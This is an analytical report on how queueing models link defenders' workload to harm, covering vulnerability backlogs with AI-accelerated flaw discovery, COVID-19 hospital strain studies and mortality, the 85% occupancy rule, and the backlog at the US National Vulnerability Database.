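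The supply of undiscovered flaws also changes, growing as developers introduce new flaws and shrinking as testers find old ones or developers retire old code. In an invented example, a system has 1,000 hidden flaws, all of which would need action. Testers find 4% of them a month and developers add 40 new ones, so the total holds steady. AI then makes discovery eight times faster. Discoveries jump from 40 to 320 a month, and a team that can fix 100 a month builds up a backlog that peaks at about 400 after five months. As fewer hidden flaws remain, discoveries fall, and the team clears its backlog after about 14 months. From then on it receives about 40 flaws a month, as before, although the AI tool is still running.

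In the long run, the load depends mainly on how fast developers introduce flaws. Faster discovery alone causes a surge that may be long and damaging but eventually ends. Overload would become permanent if developers, perhaps using AI coding tools, introduced flaws faster than the team could fix them.

To link the backlog to attacks, Faghani adds up the exposure windows of all open flaws, weighting each by how easily attackers can use the flaw and how important the system is. Faghani then divides the total by triage quality, which drops when responders are overloaded. Overload therefore raises exposure in three ways, by increasing the backlog, lengthening the average window and lowering triage quality. If the first two double and triage quality halves, exposure rises eightfold.

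The fall in triage quality is an assumption, but Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar effect for people who check AI output. A reviewer who weighs their time against the harm from missed errors will skip a draft if its chance of containing an error is below a threshold. That threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from a missed error. A longer queue makes the reviewer's time more valuable, which raises the threshold. In their numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then skips doubtful drafts that they would have checked when the queue was shorter.

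The last part of Faghani's model concerns the spread of an intrusion from one system to another. The ease of spreading from system i to system j is

M_ij = w_ij(1 − S_ij)(1 − e^(−ζB_j)),

where w_ij is the strength of their connection, S_ij is the strength of the barriers between them (segmentation), and ζ sets how much a backlog at the receiving system helps the intruder. Faghani proves that a small intrusion dies out if κ times the spectral radius of M is below δ, and grows if it is above. The spectral radius measures how fast repeated passes through the network multiply the intrusion, κ scales the overall speed of spread, and δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems.

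Suppose every system connects to ten others with strength 0.1 and no barriers. The spectral radius is 1 − e^(−ζB). With ζ = 0.55, κ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.26 open flaws per system. An intrusion would die out with one open flaw per system but spread with two. Even with two, it would die out if barriers weakened every connection by 60%. A threshold like this could make harm rise suddenly as a backlog grows, although the proof covers only small intrusions and assumes the backlog stays constant while they spread.

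### What Faghani's simulation found

Faghani ran the simulated network of 260 systems for 70 time steps, with AI speeding up discovery by factors from 1 to 10. Backlogs and the compromised share of the network both rose as the factor increased. Faghani then compared defences on a network with a few highly connected hubs, with discovery sped up eightfold, and averaged 32 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Open flaws per system | Compromised share, weighted by importance | Steps until 20% compromised |
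|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled remediation capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.41 |
| Segmentation (connections 60% weaker) | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.38 |

In these results, doubling remediation did better than segmentation on every measure, and adding segmentation to it lowered the compromised share only from 0.657 to 0.623. This is the opposite of what the paper's abstract reports, which is that segmentation can reduce the spread of compromise more effectively than faster remediation in hub-dominated networks. A likely reason is that attackers in the simulation broke into many systems directly, so barriers between systems protected few of them.

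The result favours response capacity, but it is weak evidence about real networks. Whatever the defence, attackers held a fifth of the simulated network within about two and a half steps, even though systems had fewer than one open flaw on average. The settings therefore describe a network that falls almost at once. The equation for compromise also has no recovery term, so a compromised system stays compromised, and the simulation does not test the theorem's containment threshold.

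A deeper limitation is that undiscovered flaws create no risk in the model, so finding a flaw can only make matters worse until someone fixes it. In reality, attackers also find flaws that defenders have missed, and defenders can prevent attacks by finding those flaws earlier. The model is therefore useful for explaining how a backlog might cause harm, but not for judging whether faster discovery is good or bad overall.

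### When attackers and defenders both speed up

In the simplest example from Yun and colleagues, the patching rate doesn't depend on how many flaws are open, but the exploitation rate grows with that number. Five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI quadruples the rate at which flaws arrive and also quadruples the speed of patching and exploitation, attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If only patching stays at its old speed, they exploit 13.23.

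Under equal acceleration, the rate of exploits rises from 2.06 to 8.24, exactly in proportion to the fourfold speedup, although the paper's introduction calls the increase "superlinear". Everything happens four times as fast, and the same share of flaws ends in an exploit. Whether this is worse depends on whether flaws keep arriving at the new rate. If they do, the harm per year quadruples. If AI only uncovers a fixed stock of old flaws sooner, the higher rate lasts a quarter as long and the total number of exploits is unchanged.

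This example counts against using overload as the main measure of risk. The load ratio, which is arrivals divided by patching capacity, stays at 2 when attackers and defenders speed up equally, even though exploits quadruple. A count of exploits would show the increase. The load ratio does rise, from 2 to 8, when only the attackers speed up.

The published rates are also inconsistent. In a steady queue, as many flaws must leave as arrive. With 20 arriving and at most 2.5 patched, attackers must exploit at least 17.5, not 13.23. The same correction raises the other two figures to at least 2.5 and 10. If the corrected figures are at those minimums, the fourfold rise remains, and the attackers' advantage in the third case grows somewhat, to seven times the starting rate.

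Yun and colleagues also prove that if patching times have a sufficiently heavy tail, a large backlog today makes a large one likely far into the future, even if new flaws arrive independently of one another. Their proof assumes unlimited patching capacity, so the backlog persists because a few fixes are very slow, not because the team is overloaded. A backlog that lasts for years therefore does not by itself show that a team has too little capacity.

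The researchers checked the model against 4,410 open-source flaws from ARVO, a public dataset covering 260 projects from December 2016 to May 2024. They had to divide those years into periods with different capacities because no single setting matched the whole record. The fitted model closely reproduces how often the backlog was each size. ARVO contains no records of exploitation, so the fit tests only the patching half of the model, not the race with attackers.

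They used the same records to test a learning algorithm that shifts patching effort to when the queue is longest. In simulation, it cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% with the same total budget. But the simulation completes patches within six-minute steps, which leaves out the time needed to write and test a fix.

### Estimating capacity from tickets

A load ratio requires a figure for capacity, which outsiders rarely have. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* tries to infer capacity from when tickets open and close. The method estimates the number of staff and the daily capacity that would produce the observed backlog. The paper applies it to the ARVO flaws and to a large logistics company's private security tickets from 2019 to 2025. The company's staffing and output records made it possible to check the estimates.

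The estimates of staff were within 8% of the company's records in all three periods. The estimates of capacity were less reliable. Two were within 10%, but for October 2019 to April 2020 the method gave 32.9 tickets a day, 39% above the recorded 23.6. This error is outside the paper's claimed accuracy of 91–96%, and it falls in the most unsettled period, when the company moved to remote work. At 28 tickets a day, the load ratio would be a comfortable 0.85 using the estimated capacity, but 1.19 using the recorded capacity.

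The recorded figure may not measure capacity either. The company closed about 33 tickets a day in 2019 and 15 a day after April 2020, with nearly the same number of staff. The paper interprets this as a fall in capacity, but the usual number of weekly incidents also fell, from about 200 to 100. A team that receives less work will close fewer tickets, even if it could handle more. The analysis also leaves out the end of the record, when new detection software caused a surge in alerts, so it did not test the method on the company's largest increase in load.

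### How well the results are supported

The general queueing formulas are theorems or well-tested approximations. The security models add assumptions, several of which include numbers that nobody appears to have measured.

| Result | Kind of support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little's law | Theorem | Needs a queue that is stable over the long run |
| W = 1/(μ − λ), Erlang C and the priority formula | Theorems for random arrivals and handling times | Real arrivals come in bursts |
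| Cascade threshold (Faghani) | Theorem for small intrusions and a constant backlog | No measured values for ζ or κ |
| Worse triage under load (Faghani) | Assumption | No measured value for γ, the sensitivity to overload |
| Remediation compared with segmentation (Faghani) | Simulation with invented inputs | No measured value for β, which turns exposure into a chance of compromise |
| Effect of fourfold acceleration (Yun and colleagues) | Numerical example | No data on exploitation |
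| Long memory of backlogs (Yun and colleagues) | Theorem | Assumes unlimited capacity |

Other inputs are easier to obtain. Faghani suggests estimating fixing capacity from past ticket closures, the AI acceleration factor from the extra findings AI tools produce, and the introduction of flaws from release schedules and defects found after release.

### Making damage depend on load

Queueing formulas can add the defenders' workload to risk models like SaferAI's. An attack's chance of success can then depend on how long flaws go unpatched, and its damage on how long incident responders take to get to it.

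Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each one that succeeds causes $500,000 of damage. An attempt succeeds if the attacker reaches a flaw before the patching team does, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−hW), where W is the average time to patch and h is 0.2 per week. When the team that can handle 100 reports a week receives 90, W is 0.1 weeks, about 2% of attempts succeed, and the yearly damage is about $10 million. At 99 reports a week, W eventually reaches one week, 18% of attempts succeed, and the same 1,000 attempts cause about $91 million of damage a year.

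That case is extreme because it assumes every attack exploits a flaw in the patching queue. Many attackers instead use stolen passwords, deceive employees or exploit flaws that defenders don't know about. If only a quarter of the original $10 million came from flaws in the queue, the total would rise to about $30 million. If none did, it would stay at $10 million. How well overload predicts damage therefore depends heavily on the share of attacks that a faster response would have stopped.

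The damage per success can vary in the same way. Suppose an intrusion costs $480,000 plus $200,000 for each week until responders contain it. If containment time also grows from 0.1 weeks to one week, the average loss rises from $500,000 to $680,000, and the $30 million becomes about $41 million. Successful attacks also create new work for responders, so a hundred intrusions in one month can do more damage than a hundred spread over a year. A model that multiplies fixed averages would give the same estimate for both.

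To replace these invented numbers, researchers would need records of both workload and successful attacks from the same organisations. Neither ARVO nor the logistics company's tickets include exploitation data. Faghani's proposed first step for ζ is to compare organisations' unresolved backlogs with how far intrusions later spread, or nearly spread, through their networks.

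## What hospitals learned about forecasting overload and its cost in lives

Hospitals keep records of both workload and harm, including how many patients they had on a given day, how ill those patients were and who died. During the COVID-19 pandemic, workload rose and fell at different times across thousands of hospitals, so researchers could compare people with the same disease in calm and crowded hospitals.

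### Forecasting a shortage of beds

A surge model uses a forecast of illness to predict overload. It multiplies expected daily admissions by the average length of stay to estimate how many beds those patients will occupy (Little's law again), then subtracts the free staffed beds to find the shortfall. Martin, McDonald and colleagues (2021) built a model of this kind for ward and intensive care beds in *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care*.

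Suppose a city expects 40 COVID-19 admissions a day, and a fifth of these patients need ten days in an intensive care unit (ICU). They will need 80 ICU beds, so if 60 are free, the city will be 20 short. But if 50 people a day are admitted and ICU stays last 14 days, they will need 140 beds, and the shortfall will be 80. Modest errors in two inputs quadruple the shortfall because the forecast shortfall was a small difference between two larger numbers, the beds needed and the beds free.

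The best-known early forecasts came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. On 26 March 2020 it forecast that the US would be short of about 64,000 hospital beds at a peak in mid-April, with an uncertainty range of 8,000 to 251,000. The model fitted a curve to reported deaths and used it to estimate hospital use. In early April, new data from several states showed fewer admissions per death than IHME had assumed, and it nearly halved its forecast of the beds needed at the peak. But IHME was too optimistic about how quickly the epidemic would end. It had forecast about 81,000 deaths over four months, and the US passed that total in mid-May.

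Researchers at the University of Texas used a model to find how many daily COVID-19 admissions should trigger tighter restrictions in Austin to keep the city's ICUs from overflowing. Admissions give earlier warning than occupancy, since each new patient will need a bed for days or weeks.

### Alert levels tied to capacity

Some governments included hospital capacity in the criteria for their official alert levels. In Japan, the share of COVID-19 beds in use in each prefecture was a key indicator for declaring a state of emergency, according to *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate and In-hospital Mortality Among COVID-19 Patients*. Under a state of emergency, authorities asked residents to stay at home and businesses to shorten their hours or close.

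The UK reserved the highest of its five COVID-19 alert levels for a material risk that the epidemic would overwhelm health services. Its chief medical officers moved to level 5 on 4 January 2021, warning that this could happen in parts of the National Health Service within 21 days. *Does Unprecedented ICU Capacity Strain, As Experienced During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wilcox, Rowan and colleagues, 2022) reports that ICU crowding in England, Wales and Northern Ireland peaked 21 days after the warning. On average, a patient admitted to an ICU that day joined 35 others in the unit, up from 17 before the pandemic.

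In February 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a public map based on infections with "community levels" that relied mainly on hospital data. A county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week was rated high if it had at least 20 new COVID-19 admissions per 100,000, or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of staffed beds. At 200 or more cases, the thresholds dropped to 10 admissions or 10% of beds.

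The change suited a time when vaccines had weakened the link between infection and severe illness, and many people tested at home without reporting the result. But people usually enter hospital days or weeks after infection, so a county's level could stay low while the virus spread quickly. The level was also a poor guide to personal risk. Someone with a weak immune system needs to know how likely they are to catch the virus, which they can't judge from the number of free beds.

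Another possible weakness of a capacity-based alert is that it warns when services are about to fail, which is too late for any patients who die for lack of care well before the hospital is full.

### Measuring strain

Occupancy treats every patient as the same amount of work. A team led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed a *surge index* that, as NIH (2021) explained, takes account of the number of COVID-19 patients, how ill they are and the hospital's usual bed capacity. The formula appears in a Canadian study that reused it, by McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*. For each hospital and month,

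surge index = 10 × (A + 2B + 5C) / beds before the pandemic.

C is the number of COVID-19 patients on mechanical ventilators. B is the number in intensive care or on breathing support through a mask, but not on a ventilator, and A is the number of all other COVID-19 patients. Suppose a 200-bed hospital admits 60 COVID-19 patients in a month. Of these, 44 go to ordinary wards, 10 go to intensive care without a ventilator, and 6 need ventilators. The hospital's index is 4.7. If 10 of the ward patients had needed ventilators, the index would be 6.7 with the same number of admissions.

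The index leaves out patients with other illnesses, the length of each stay and the number of staff, so it is not a load ratio. McAlister and colleagues warn that it can't show what share of a hospital's resources COVID-19 patients are using. A score of 10 has no meaning by itself, so researchers rank hospitals by the index and compare the most strained with the least.

Other teams used simpler ratios but disagreed about what to compare patient numbers with. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, tried two measures in US veterans' hospitals. Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, studied English hospitals. The national study *Strain on Scarce Intensive Care Beds Drives Reduced Patient Volumes* compared each unit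 with its own past, as Wilcox and colleagues did.

| Study | Number of patients | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bravata and colleagues, "load" | COVID-19 patients in the ICU | ICU beds before the pandemic |
| Bravata and colleagues, "demand" | COVID-19 patients in the ICU | The hospital's own peak during the study |
| Wilde and colleagues | Patients in beds that can support a ventilator | All such beds, including emergency additions |
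| Wilcox and colleagues | All patients in the ICU | The unit's range over the previous year |
| *Strain on Scarce Intensive Care Beds Drives Reduced Patient Volumes* | All patients in the ICU | The unit's average in 2018 and 2019 |

A hospital with 60 ICU beds and 20 COVID-19 patients in them has a load of 33% by Bravata and colleagues' first measure. By their second measure, demand, it scores 100% if 20 is the most such patients it ever had. They found that demand predicted deaths more consistently than load did. They suspect this is because hospitals added beds during the pandemic, some many more than others, which made the old bed count a poor measure of capacity. But demand doesn't take capacity into account, so a hospital would score 100% in its worst week even if that week was mild.

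### Deaths among COVID-19 patients

The NIH-led team studied 144,116 adults with COVID-19 in 558 US hospitals between March and August 2020. It ranked every month at every hospital by the surge index and compared the odds of dying, after adjusting for differences between patients. *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reports that the odds were 11% higher between the 50th and 75th percentiles than in the calmer half of hospital-months, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high in the top 1%. If 15% of patients would have died in a calm hospital, doubling the odds raises the share to 26%, which is less than double the risk.

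The researchers calculated that surges may have caused 5,868 of the deaths, or 23.2%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3,584 to 8,171 deaths, and the calculation assumes that crowding explains the remaining difference between calm and crowded hospitals.

More than half of the patients (54%) entered hospital during the busiest tenth of hospital-months. Because a typical hospital-month was fairly calm, averaging the index across hospitals would have hidden the crowding that most patients faced. The link between crowding and death was stronger from June to August than in the spring, although doctors had better treatments by then.

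Neupane, Warner and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Hospital Type and Resilience During COVID-19 Caseload Stress*, applied the index to the Delta wave. Among 223,380 patients in 620 US hospitals between July and November 2021, they attributed 7,375 deaths, about one in five, to strain. These deaths occurred even though few hospitals reached extreme strain. According to AJMC (2024), 515 of the 620 rose above the midpoint of the index at least once, but only 21 reached the top 1%.

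The Delta study mainly set out to test whether better-equipped hospitals withstood surges better, and apparently they did not. The relationship between strain and death was similar in small hospitals with a single ICU and in advanced centres with machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) reports that the result held when the researchers excluded patients transferred between hospitals and when they used other measures of strain.

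Smaller studies and those outside the US had more mixed results. Researchers followed ICU patients at 34 hospital systems in Colorado from August 2020 to March 2022, according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals impact of ICU demand on COVID-19 patient mortality in Colorado*. The table gives each study's estimate for COVID-19 patients when strain was high. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

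| Study | Comparison | Ratio of odds of death (hazard for Bravata) |
|---|---|---|
| Bravata and colleagues, March to August 2020 | Above 75% of the hospital's peak vs 25% or less | 1.94 (1.46–2.59) |
| McAlister and colleagues, April 2020 to September 2021 | Top 1% of surge index vs lower three-quarters | 1.80 (1.24–2.61) |
| Wilde and colleagues, April to December 2020 | Above 85% occupancy vs 45–85% | 1.23 (1.08–1.39) |
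| Wilcox and colleagues, first wave | More than 50% above the unit's earlier maximum vs typical | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Wilcox and colleagues, second wave | Same | 1.15 (1.00–1.31) |
| Medical Xpress, Delta period | High vs lower ICU occupancy | About 1.26 |

The Colorado researchers found no such increase before or after the Delta period, although high ventilator use was associated with more deaths during both the Delta and Omicron waves. Bravata and colleagues found no clear link at middle levels of demand. Their estimate for units operating above their normal number of beds was higher still, at 2.35, but it is based on only 35 ICU patients.

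The lack of a link in the UK's first wave is harder to explain, because Wilcox and colleagues studied 130,689 patients and had unusually good data on how ill they were. They suggest that cancelling other work protected COVID-19 patients at first, but that the second wave was too large and lasted too long for this to be enough. Evidence from France also suggests that the duration of strain matters. *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients* found excess deaths in regions where COVID-19 patients had filled at least 75% of ICU beds for more than ten days.

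*Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* found that in one large, adequately resourced US health system, the odds of death were 2.64 times as high during the winter surge of 2020 as before it, and returned to their earlier level afterwards. But the study included only 536 patients from before the surge, and it compared periods instead of measuring load, so other changes that winter could have contributed.

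A Japanese study came closest to comparing a count of events with a measure of workload as predictors of death. *Increased national critical care demands were associated with a higher mortality* examined 8,327 patients on ventilators in 264 centres. Mortality rose with the number of critically ill COVID-19 patients in the country at the time, but showed no independent link to the daily number of new cases. This favours workload as the better predictor, though the number of critically ill patients doesn't measure capacity. Case numbers also depended on the amount of testing, so they may have predicted deaths poorly because the data were poor.

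The largest estimates of deaths come from the study with the weakest design, *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021). CISA, the agency that keeps the KEV catalogue, studied hospitals because it is also responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. It compared ICU occupancy with excess deaths (deaths above the expected number) from July 2020 to July 2021. Excess deaths rose two, four and six weeks after occupancy did. CISA's model predicted 12,000 excess deaths over two weeks if nationwide ICU occupancy reached 75%, and 80,000 if it exceeded 100%.

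Those totals include people who died of COVID-19 itself. A wave of infection fills ICUs and also kills people whom no hospital could have saved, so occupancy would predict excess deaths even if crowding did no harm. French and colleagues describe high occupancy as a marker of wider problems rather than a direct cause. Their study can help predict deaths, but it cannot separate the effect of the virus from the effect of overload.

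### Patients with other illnesses

Patients with other illnesses provide a better test, because they don't have COVID-19 but share a hospital's nurses and doctors with patients who do. In *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals*, Meille, Owens and colleagues (2024) examined 19 million hospital stays at 3,283 hospitals. They compared weeks with at least 15 COVID-19 admissions per 100 beds to weeks with fewer than one per 100 beds, using each hospital's record in the same months of 2019 as a baseline.

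The hospitals' death rate for six common conditions and procedures was 2.83 per 100 patients in 2019. In 2020 it was 0.30 per 100 higher in surge weeks than in quiet ones, an increase of about a tenth. The difference was 21% for heart failure and 29% for hip fractures. Pressure ulcers, which good nursing can often prevent, were also more common in surge weeks. In quiet weeks their rate was 32% lower than in 2019, possibly because each nurse had fewer patients. If so, spare capacity improves ordinary care as well as preventing disaster.

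Wilcox and colleagues found a similar effect in British ICUs. Patients without COVID-19 had 16% higher odds of death when the unit was above its earlier maximum and 30% higher odds when it was more than 50% above that maximum. This effect was present in both waves, unlike the effect on COVID-19 patients.

Among surgical patients, the link between hospital overload and deaths depended on whether the operation could wait. *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* found that, in the first months of the pandemic, hospitals with a very heavy COVID-19 burden had larger increases in deaths after urgent and emergency operations (odds ratios 1.59 and 1.40) than hospitals with a light one. There was no clear difference for elective surgery, which hospitals could postpone.

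Canada is the main exception. McAlister and colleagues followed 114,414 patients in Alberta and Ontario who had heart failure, lung disease, stroke, acute heart problems or urinary infections, but not COVID-19. Their adjusted risk of death did not differ significantly between calm and strained months. Without adjustment, 9.0% of patients died in the calmer half of hospital-months and 9.7% in the most strained 1%. That last group had only 1,533 patients, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

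Canadian hospitals were 92% full on average before the pandemic, compared with 64% in the US. A simple reading of queueing theory would predict more harm from a surge in Canada. McAlister and colleagues speculate that staff there were used to working near capacity. Hospitals also treat stroke and acute heart problems through fast-track procedures, which stayed in place. The study may also have missed some harm, because it counted only people who reached hospital. Older people and those with several illnesses made up a smaller share of admissions during surges, and some of them may have died at home.

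### Whether crowded hospitals had sicker patients

Crowded hospitals may have received patients who were already more likely to die, since nobody assigned patients to hospitals at random. The evidence was divided even before the pandemic. McAlister and colleagues cite a review in which 18 of 30 observational studies linked strain to higher mortality.

Triage can create a false link between overload and death rates. Suppose an ICU has eight patients with a 50% risk of death and two with a 20% risk. When beds run short, the two less ill patients move to an ordinary ward, where the usual risk is 5%. The average risk in the ICU rises from 44% to 50%, and the average on the ward rises too, although no patient's risk has changed. Studies that cover only ICU patients are open to this error. The NIH-led study counted everyone in the hospital with COVID-19, so moving patients between wards could not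 have produced its overall result.

A hospital under pressure might also admit only the sickest people. In the NIH-led data, 10% of patients at the calmer hospitals in spring 2020 needed a breathing tube on arrival, compared with 4.3% at the most strained. This suggests that patients at crowded hospitals were not sicker. But doctors short of ventilators may have put off using them, which would lower the figure for crowded hospitals however sick their patients were.

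The two UK studies show how much adjusting for severity of illness might matter. Wilde and colleagues knew patients' ages and chronic illnesses but had no measurements of their condition on admission. Wilcox and colleagues had those measurements, and found that patients who entered ICUs under high strain were slightly sicker. After adjusting for this, they found no effect of strain on COVID-19 patients in the first wave, which supplied many of Wilde and colleagues' cases. The studies also measured strain differently, so the missing data may not fully explain their different results. Wilde and colleagues defend their result with national audit data, in which the average severity of ICU admissions barely changed over the period. They also found a stronger link with a patient's average exposure to crowding over the whole stay than with crowding on the first day, as one would expect if crowding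 causes the harm.

Meille and colleagues answer the same objection by pointing out that their patients were slightly younger and had fewer chronic illnesses in surge weeks, so the adjusted figures might understate the harm. The Canadian data weaken this argument. Patients there were also younger and had fewer chronic illnesses during surges, yet more of them needed intensive care and ventilators. People who delay going to hospital may have good long-term health and still arrive sicker.

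Other differences are hard to adjust for with the available records. 2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals* notes that the Delta study did not account for vaccination. New variants could also fill hospitals and be deadlier at the same time. The virus also kept staff off work. At the peak of the first wave, absence in English hospitals reached about three times its normal 4%, so a bed count would have overstated capacity.

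Overload probably caused deaths. Several studies agree on this despite covering different patients and measuring strain in different ways, and patients without COVID-19 were often affected too. The size of the effect is much less certain, because estimates such as "one death in four" depend on adjustments that nobody can fully check.

### A gradual rise or a threshold

Wilde and colleagues found that the odds of death rose steadily with occupancy and were 59% higher in a completely full unit than in an empty one. They found no level up to which hospitals could safely fill their units. Patients in units less than 45% full had lower odds of death than those in units between 45% and 85% full. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the Delta study also found a gradual increase, with no point at which deaths jumped.

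Swiss data show a threshold in ICU occupancy above which survival fell. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* estimated 40-day survival at 81.5% when occupancy was 50%, 81.0% when it was 70%, and 78.2% when it was 80%. It also estimated that keeping occupancy at 70% would have prevented 137 deaths, or 4.8% of the deaths in periods above that level. That share is far below the American estimates of 20–25%, although those use a different baseline and cover whole waves. Bravata and colleagues' results also look more like a threshold, with mortality clearly increasing only above 75% of peak demand.

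French and colleagues report a third shape, in which deaths rise exponentially with occupancy. Their type of regression normally assumes that the logarithm of deaths changes linearly with occupancy, so deaths themselves follow an exponential curve. The steep rise near full occupancy therefore comes partly from the choice of model.

The studies disagree partly because they count beds differently. The Swiss threshold of 70% of all ICU beds corresponded to about 85% of certified beds in the second wave, and the English figures included beds that hospitals had added in an emergency. Pooling data from many hospitals can also hide thresholds. Suppose ten hospitals each have a sharp threshold, the first at 55% occupancy, the next at 60%, and so on up to 100%. As occupancy rises, they cross their thresholds one by one, and the average risk climbs in almost a straight line. National data can therefore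 show a steady rise in risk even if the risk at each hospital jumps suddenly.

Unlike the queues in the formulas, which make people wait, a crowded hospital often takes the next patient and gives each nurse more to do. Care can then worsen gradually, long before anyone has to wait for a bed. If that happened in England, an alert that sounds only when services are about to fail would miss much of the harm. Wilde and colleagues conclude this and recommend keeping occupancy low instead of waiting until it reaches an arbitrary threshold.

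### The 85% rule

The most familiar threshold in hospital planning is an average bed occupancy of 85%. Wilde and colleagues used it as their boundary for high occupancy, citing guidance from the UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine. *A Model to Compare International Hospital Bed Numbers* calls the idea that 85% is ideal for a whole hospital an "urban myth".

People often trace the figure to a simulation by Bagust and colleagues. According to *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers*, the simulation covered a single pool of 200 medical beds and assumed unusually little difference between summer and winter. At 80–85% average occupancy, patients began to have trouble getting a bed immediately, and at around 90%, crises appeared. Those results apply to a pool of that size, not to a ten-bed ICU or a hospital made up of many small units.

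Erlang B, which is related to the Erlang C formula but applies when patients cannot wait, gives the share of patients that a unit with random arrivals has to turn away because every bed is full. The table shows how much a unit's size affects the average occupancy at which that share is 1%.

| Beds in the unit | Average occupancy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 200 | 89% |

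A ten-bed unit that averaged 85% occupancy would have to turn away about a third of its patients. Maternity, children's and intensive care units therefore need to run well below 85%, while a day surgery unit that books patients from a waiting list can be close to 100% full during opening hours. Reported occupancy can also understate how full a hospital gets. Hospitals traditionally count beds at midnight, when occupancy is near its lowest, as *Addressing the Knowledge Deficit in Hospital Bed Planning* points out, and an annual average hides the winter peak.

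Small units can gain some of the advantages of large ones by sharing patients. During the second wave, UK hospitals moved more than 1,000 critical care patients for lack of capacity. An editorial published with the NIH-led study called for coordination across regions instead of "every hospital for itself". But sharing requires a nearby hospital with the right beds. *Pediatric Bed Capacity, Bed Strain, and Load Imbalance* found that 159 of 254 US regions had at least one week of strain on children's beds in the autumn and winter of 2022. The median region had only one hospital with children's beds.

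### What carries over to other responders

Hospitals' way of measuring strain is a useful model for other fields. Software teams could weight flaws by the work they require, as the surge index weights patients, and compare their load with their own past load. They could report both the average load over all weeks and the load when a typical serious flaw arrives, because most of the work may arrive in the busiest weeks.

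Capacity is harder to define outside medicine. Two inspectors would at least count the same number of beds in a hospital, although Bravata and colleagues found that the number of usable ICU beds in veterans' hospitals depended on how many staff were available. An hour of a security analyst's time is a less consistent unit, because a case that takes a new analyst all day may take an experienced one ten minutes.

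Outcomes are also less visible than in hospitals, which record nearly every patient death. A company may never discover that someone broke into its network, and overload can reduce the number of intrusions that teams confirm, so a study like Meille and colleagues' could miss the harm in the busiest weeks. Researchers would also struggle to adjust for how vulnerable each company was to begin with, since there is no accepted equivalent of a patient's age and medical history.

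Unlike patients or a virus in a hospital, attackers can deliberately exploit responders' limited capacity. They can send false alarms to keep analysts busy, or wait until a team is dealing with another emergency. If they do, a high load would attract attacks as well as make them more damaging, and the relationship between load and harm could change whenever attackers learned how the team worked.

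Load sharing may also help less with software flaws than with COVID-19 patients, whom an ambulance can take to a hospital with a free bed. When a flaw affects a widely used software library, the other organisations that might have helped are busy with the same problem.

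## The backlog at the US vulnerability database

The enrichment queue at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has one of the longest public records of any queue in software security. Outsiders can count both the CVE records that arrive and the ones that analysts finish. The fullest account of how the NVD fell behind is *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. The evaluation covers October 2023 to December 2025, before the largest rise in AI-found flaws.

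### How the queue stopped moving

Contractors do nearly all the enrichment. In January 2021 a larger company bought the firm that employed the analysts, which made the firm ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor, but the old contract ran out in February 2024 with no replacement in place, and processing almost stopped. That April, Cisco Talos (2024) calculated that the NVD was analysing about 2.9% of the CVEs it received. Dividing arrivals by output gives a load ratio of roughly 34, and arrivals had not risen nearly that much. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

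The NVD was also short of money. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and nothing the next year. According to the inspector general, the division chief in charge of the database was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders moved extra funds to it only after enrichment had been stopped for over a month.

NIST's lawyers dispute this in a reply printed with the evaluation. They write that the division did ask for more money, that the inspector general knew this, and that NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million in the same period. One-time transfers brought the NVD $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, or 53–60% of what CISA had paid each year. The inspector general kept the criticism in the final version. Both sides attribute the start of the backlog to a loss of money and staff.

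### The promise to clear it by September

At the start of June 2024, about 13,000 records were in the backlog. NIST announced that it would clear them by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would require processing about 6,200 records a month. Clearing the backlog alone would take 3,250 a month over those four months, so the calculation implies that about 2,950 new records were arriving each month.

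NIST had never processed more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in a month. The inspector general estimated that it could have reached about 5,300 if every analyst had been fully trained and had done nothing but enrichment. At that rate the backlog would have shrunk by 2,350 a month and disappeared in mid-November, about six weeks after the deadline. So the deadline was unrealistic even with a full team, but the lack of one mattered far more, and the backlog grew to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

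The backlog grew even though the analysts were working faster, so their output alone would not have revealed the problem. In a 15 April notice, NIST (2026) reported that they had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But about 48,150 CVEs were published that year, by the CVE.ICU count that KIberblick cites, so the NVD fell roughly 6,000 further behind.

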